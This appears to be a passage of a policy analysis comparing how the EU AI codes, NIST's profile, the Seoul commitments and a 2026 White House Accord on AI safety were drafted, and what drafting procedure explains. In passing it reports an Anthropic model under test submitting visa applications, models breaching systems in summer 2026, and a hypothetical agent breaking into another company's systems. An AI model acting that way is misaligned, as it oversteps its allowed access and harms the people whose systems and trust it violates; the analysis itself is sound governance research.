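In *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), Philip Harter, who had helped to develop negotiated rulemaking, argued that Coglianese had counted some rules on which the negotiators never reached full agreement, had measured the time wrongly, and had treated minor legal challenges like serious ones. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin compared eight negotiated EPA rules with six conventional ones in *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000) and found that people who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule. This result is compatible with Coglianese's findings, which were about speed and lawsuits.

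None of these studies measured strength as this comparison does, and a company cannot sue NIST over a voluntary suggestion. The Seoul procedure comes closest to a negotiated rule, but the known signatories were all companies, whereas an EPA committee would usually include environmental groups. The EU chairs did not need agreement. A later argument by Coglianese applies better here. He warned that seeking consensus can favour vague wording and issues that are easy to settle over those that matter most. The Seoul text fits this description because it sets a firm date for publishing a document but no common limit on risk. But the EU code has no common limit either, although its drafters could have written one without consensus.

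The other line of research examines whose comments change a rule after an agency has published a draft. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Only comments from business predicted the changes. Business also had more influence on rules where it submitted a larger share of the comments.

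An earlier study, Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), looked at 11 rules from three agencies. Businesses submitted most of the comments on many of them, but Golden found no general bias in their favour, and the agencies usually changed little. Yackee and Yackee's result is more reliable because their sample is larger, but it does not explain why agencies listen to companies, which may be because they are powerful or because their comments contain better technical information. Neither study covers lobbying that took place before the agency published its draft.

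NIST's profile drew about 80 submissions, similar to the average of 50 or 60 per rule in Yackee and Yackee's sample. Its recommendations also became fewer and milder, as their results would predict. But an agency writing a binding rule must respond to significant comments or risk losing in court. NIST had no such duty, so companies had less leverage over it.

The AI Office published how many comments it received on the EU code but not how many came from business, so nobody can yet repeat Yackee and Yackee's test on the drafts. Companies also had workshops with the chairs, which a count of written comments would miss.

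### The same procedure, used again

The EU has since used nearly the same procedure for a code on marking AI-generated content. This code falls under Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make such content detectable by machines and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. As before, the AI Office appointed independent experts to write the text, and the Commission could impose common rules if it found the code inadequate. Comparing the two codes therefore holds much of the law and the procedure constant.

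| | General-purpose AI code | Marking code |
|---|---|---|
| Duties covered | Articles 53 and 55 | Article 50(2) and (4) |
| Chairs and vice-chairs | 13 | six |
| Working groups | four | two |
| From opening meeting to first draft | 45 days | 42 days |
| Drafts planned before the final text | three | two |

The marking code's two groups followed the law more closely than the earlier code's groups did. One dealt with the providers who must mark content and the other with the people and organisations who must label it, whereas the earlier process split a single article among three groups. The AI Office may have learned from the coordination problems of that first process, or the new subject may have been easier to divide.

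The first drafts are the cleanest comparison, because both sets of chairs wrote them before anyone had objected to a text. The marking code's first draft, from December 2025, was already specific. Its chairs asked providers to combine several techniques, such as data attached to a file and an invisible watermark, because no single one is reliable enough. They also asked providers to give the public a free way to check whether content came from their systems, and proposed a common label for deepfakes. After about the same amount of time, the chairs of the general-purpose code had left many details open, with questions in their place.

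Haste alone therefore does not make a first draft vague. The chairs working on marking had a narrower task and established techniques to choose from, while the chairs of the safety chapter had to ask whether a consensus on risk tiers was forming. The state of the science thus explains the loose thresholds better than the deadline does, although the AI Office also had another year of experience by the second process.

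In the first draft of each code, the chairs proposed duties that the Act does not spell out: independent testing in one and free detection tools in the other. This supports a role for procedure, because experts who do not need the companies' agreement may be more willing to go beyond the legal minimum. But the AI Office organised the two processes and chose the experts for both, so its own preferences could have produced the same pattern. The marking code also has no equivalent of risk thresholds or serious incident reports, so it provides no evidence of how procedure affects those provisions.

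### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides the opposite check. Like the Seoul commitments, it is an agreement between government and companies with no law behind it, but it came more than two years later. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Much more is known about who wrote the Accord than who wrote the Seoul text. Drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before a lunch at the White House. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials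 had also helped shape the wording. These accounts rely on unnamed people, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but several sources agree on Zuckerberg's role.

The resulting Accord is one page long. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to four voluntary steps. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes three of them: "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties and originally had no timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

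| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 16 companies from six countries | six American companies |
| Outside check | explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | hire an external auditor |
| Risk thresholds | each company sets its own | not among the reported steps |
| Incident reporting | no duty | not among the reported steps |
| Details due | safety frameworks within about nine months | minimum internal standards within about four months |

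The Accord was written for six companies from one country, but it is shorter than the Seoul text and covers less. If the need for many signatures had made the Seoul text vague, the Accord should have been more exact. This counts against the idea that the number of signatories was the main problem at Seoul. However, the Accord was also drafted in only about a week, and two large companies declined to sign it, so its terms may already have been close to the limit of what companies would accept.

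The passage of time did not produce a stronger text overall either. Time may have helped with outside checks, where the Accord is firmer than Seoul. By 2026, companies were willing to promise to hire an auditor without any law requiring it. But an auditor of internal controls does a different job from an external evaluator under the EU code. If a company's controls require staff to review its agents' activity once a month, an auditor could confirm that they do so, even though an agent might break into another company's systems within an hour. An external evaluator would test what the agent can do.

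### Who is writing the Accord's standards?

Dates came two months later. After a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, the six companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a roadmap for its technical controls.
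- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies appear to be writing the standards themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which calls them "minimum internal standards" that the signatories committed to having in place. Press accounts mention no common draft, public consultation or government approval. The six companies may be coordinating, but the reported commitments don't require them to adopt the same minimum.

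The timetable also leaves the auditor with little to measure at first. The standards and the board's review have the same target date, so a committee could meet before the standards exist. The companies have agreed when to hire their auditors, but Stan points out that they haven't agreed when the auditors must finish.

Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director and chairman of the task force, may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could write one set of rules for all its members, as the US brokerage industry's does. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work only if industry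 collaborates with others, including the government. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Any such consultation began after the companies had settled the Accord's text.

Incident reporting was added differently. In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Recent events also seem to have influenced the internal controls, which should ensure that models "do not access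 digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording is close to a description of the breaches of summer 2026. An incident can evidently put a subject on the agenda within weeks, even if the procedure had left it out.

If the six companies write detailed thresholds and reporting deadlines into the standards with no binding law behind them, the AI Act will look less important as an explanation for the EU code's detail. If the standards are as general as the Accord, the comparison with the EU code still won't separate the effect of the law from that of the independent experts who drafted the code, because the Accord has neither. The Accord does suggest that companies expect some legal pressure. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which is a milder threat than the Commission could make.

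### Which effects of procedure survive?

The best-supported effect of the procedure is a small change to a provision on evaluation. The chairs moved the EU safety report's deadline to the day of release after providers objected to the published draft, and said this was why. The law had not changed, the US letter was still four months away, and five weeks is too short for the science to have changed much, so the change came from the consultation.

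Law and politics also do not explain away the effect of NIST's agenda on the profile's coverage of testing and incidents. No law required NIST to choose the working group's four topics, and NIST chose them before the executive order.

External evaluation in the EU code is the most important effect that may be due to the drafting procedure, because it stayed in the code even after the political climate had turned against it. However, civil society had also demanded it, which weakens the evidence. Under the Accord, companies accepted an outside check without independent drafters, but that check was an auditor of their own controls, which is less demanding than external evaluation.

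The other effects attributed to procedure look doubtful after these checks. The law explains the firm rules on incidents better than the working group does, and the Accord weakens the case that having 16 signatories made the Seoul text vague. It remains uncertain why the key performance indicators were dropped in March 2025, because the order of drafting made them easy to remove at the same time as politics made removing them attractive.

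Drafting procedure explains least about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts, government negotiators and agency staff had different powers and answered to different people, but they all left that decision to the companies.
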